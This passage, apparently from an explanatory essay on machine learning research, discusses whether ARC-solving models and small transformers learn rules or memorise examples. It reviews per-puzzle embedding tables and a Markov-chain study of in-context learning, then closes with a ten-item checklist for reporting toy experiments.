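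To find out what the table stores, Zhao and colleagues then replaced it with designs that share one list of numbers per puzzle, which the network adjusts for each rotated or recoloured copy. In one comparison, the full table solved 19 puzzles that none of these shared designs could. Adding a separate list of 32 numbers for each copy fixed most of the problem. The combined version had about one-fifteenth as many numbers as the full table and scored slightly higher, 80.7% against 78.5%. This mixture of shared and stored values resembles the kernel model of addition.

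#### The authors' side

Jolicoeur-Martineau discloses the labels in the paper's appendix. The paper also reports a Sudoku result that doesn't depend on separate labels, because every Sudoku follows the same rules. A version of the model trained on 1,000 very hard puzzles, with many shuffled copies of each, solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. A version with twice as many layers and half as many repetitions solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when there is so little data.

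The Hierarchical Reasoning Model team told ARC Prize that they had also tried putting the examples in the input. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that labels did much better on the small official set. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison. Zhao and colleagues report that their system can adapt to a new puzzle by training only 512 numbers while the shared weights stay fixed. The system still has to train on each new puzzle, but the shared weights must be useful for many of them.

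On this evidence, these models learn rules for particular puzzles by training on those puzzles' examples, and apply many of the rules correctly to new grids. The ARC scores don't show that the models can read the examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and infer its rule without further training.

### What a toy makes possible

Much of the argument about ARC comes from things nobody can fully check, such as which rules the puzzles share and what the 448 million numbers contain. In a good toy experiment, the experimenter knows the rule, can list or generate every relevant input, and can read all the weights. The best reason to run toy experiments is that this allows tests that are impossible on a large model.

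Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show how useful this control is. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The training set used a fixed number of chains, each with ten symbols.

A network can predict such sequences in two ways. It can store all the training chains, work out which one it is reading and look up the probabilities. Or it can count how often each symbol has followed the current one so far, which works for any chain. Gibson and colleagues calculated exactly what each method would predict, and did the same for simpler versions that ignore the order of the symbols. They then compared these predictions with the network's at every stage of training.

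Networks trained on few chains ended up storing them, while those trained on many learned to count. With an intermediate number, they first learned to count and later switched to storing the chains, so an experimenter who stopped early would have reached the opposite conclusion. Gibson and colleagues also replaced one internal signal at a time with its average, measured how much the prediction changed, and found that the different methods used different circuits. They are less sure whether there is a number of chains above which a network never goes back to storage.

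Nobody can do the same for a language model given ordinary text, because nobody knows the true next-word probabilities or has a complete list of rival methods.

Toy experiments are also useful for checking methods meant to detect memorised examples. If an experimenter deliberately mislabels some of the training examples, such a method should find them. If it fails on a network with 500 units, there is little reason to trust it on one with billions of weights.

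A toy experiment can settle some general questions too. Even on a small task, one network that learns a rule refutes the claim that networks of its kind can only memorise. For most other questions about large models, a toy gives researchers something specific to look for. Finding trigonometry in clock-face networks gave researchers a reason to look for it in language models, but they had to experiment on the language models to find out whether it was there.

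### A reporting checklist

An author who reports the following gives readers enough to judge the claim:

1. The intended rule, the full range of inputs it should cover, and the exact training examples.
2. The number of weights, including any table with separate entries for individual examples or tasks.
3. Any earlier training, and whether the network learned the new examples through its weights or received them in its input.
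4. How the author chose the held-out inputs, and what each rival solution would score on them.
5. Every setting the author tried, including training length, and whether held-out scores influenced the choice.
6. The number of runs, the share that succeeded, and the definition of success, which the author should fix in advance.
7. The results of control runs on shuffled answers, under the same settings.
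8. The network's actual answers on held-out and changed inputs, or the test slope if the answers are numbers, and any voting over several attempts.
9. For a claim about mechanism, a change inside the network that had the predicted effect, and a random change of the same size that didn't.
10. The strongest claim on the ladder that the evidence supports, and the designs, tasks and sizes that the author did not test.
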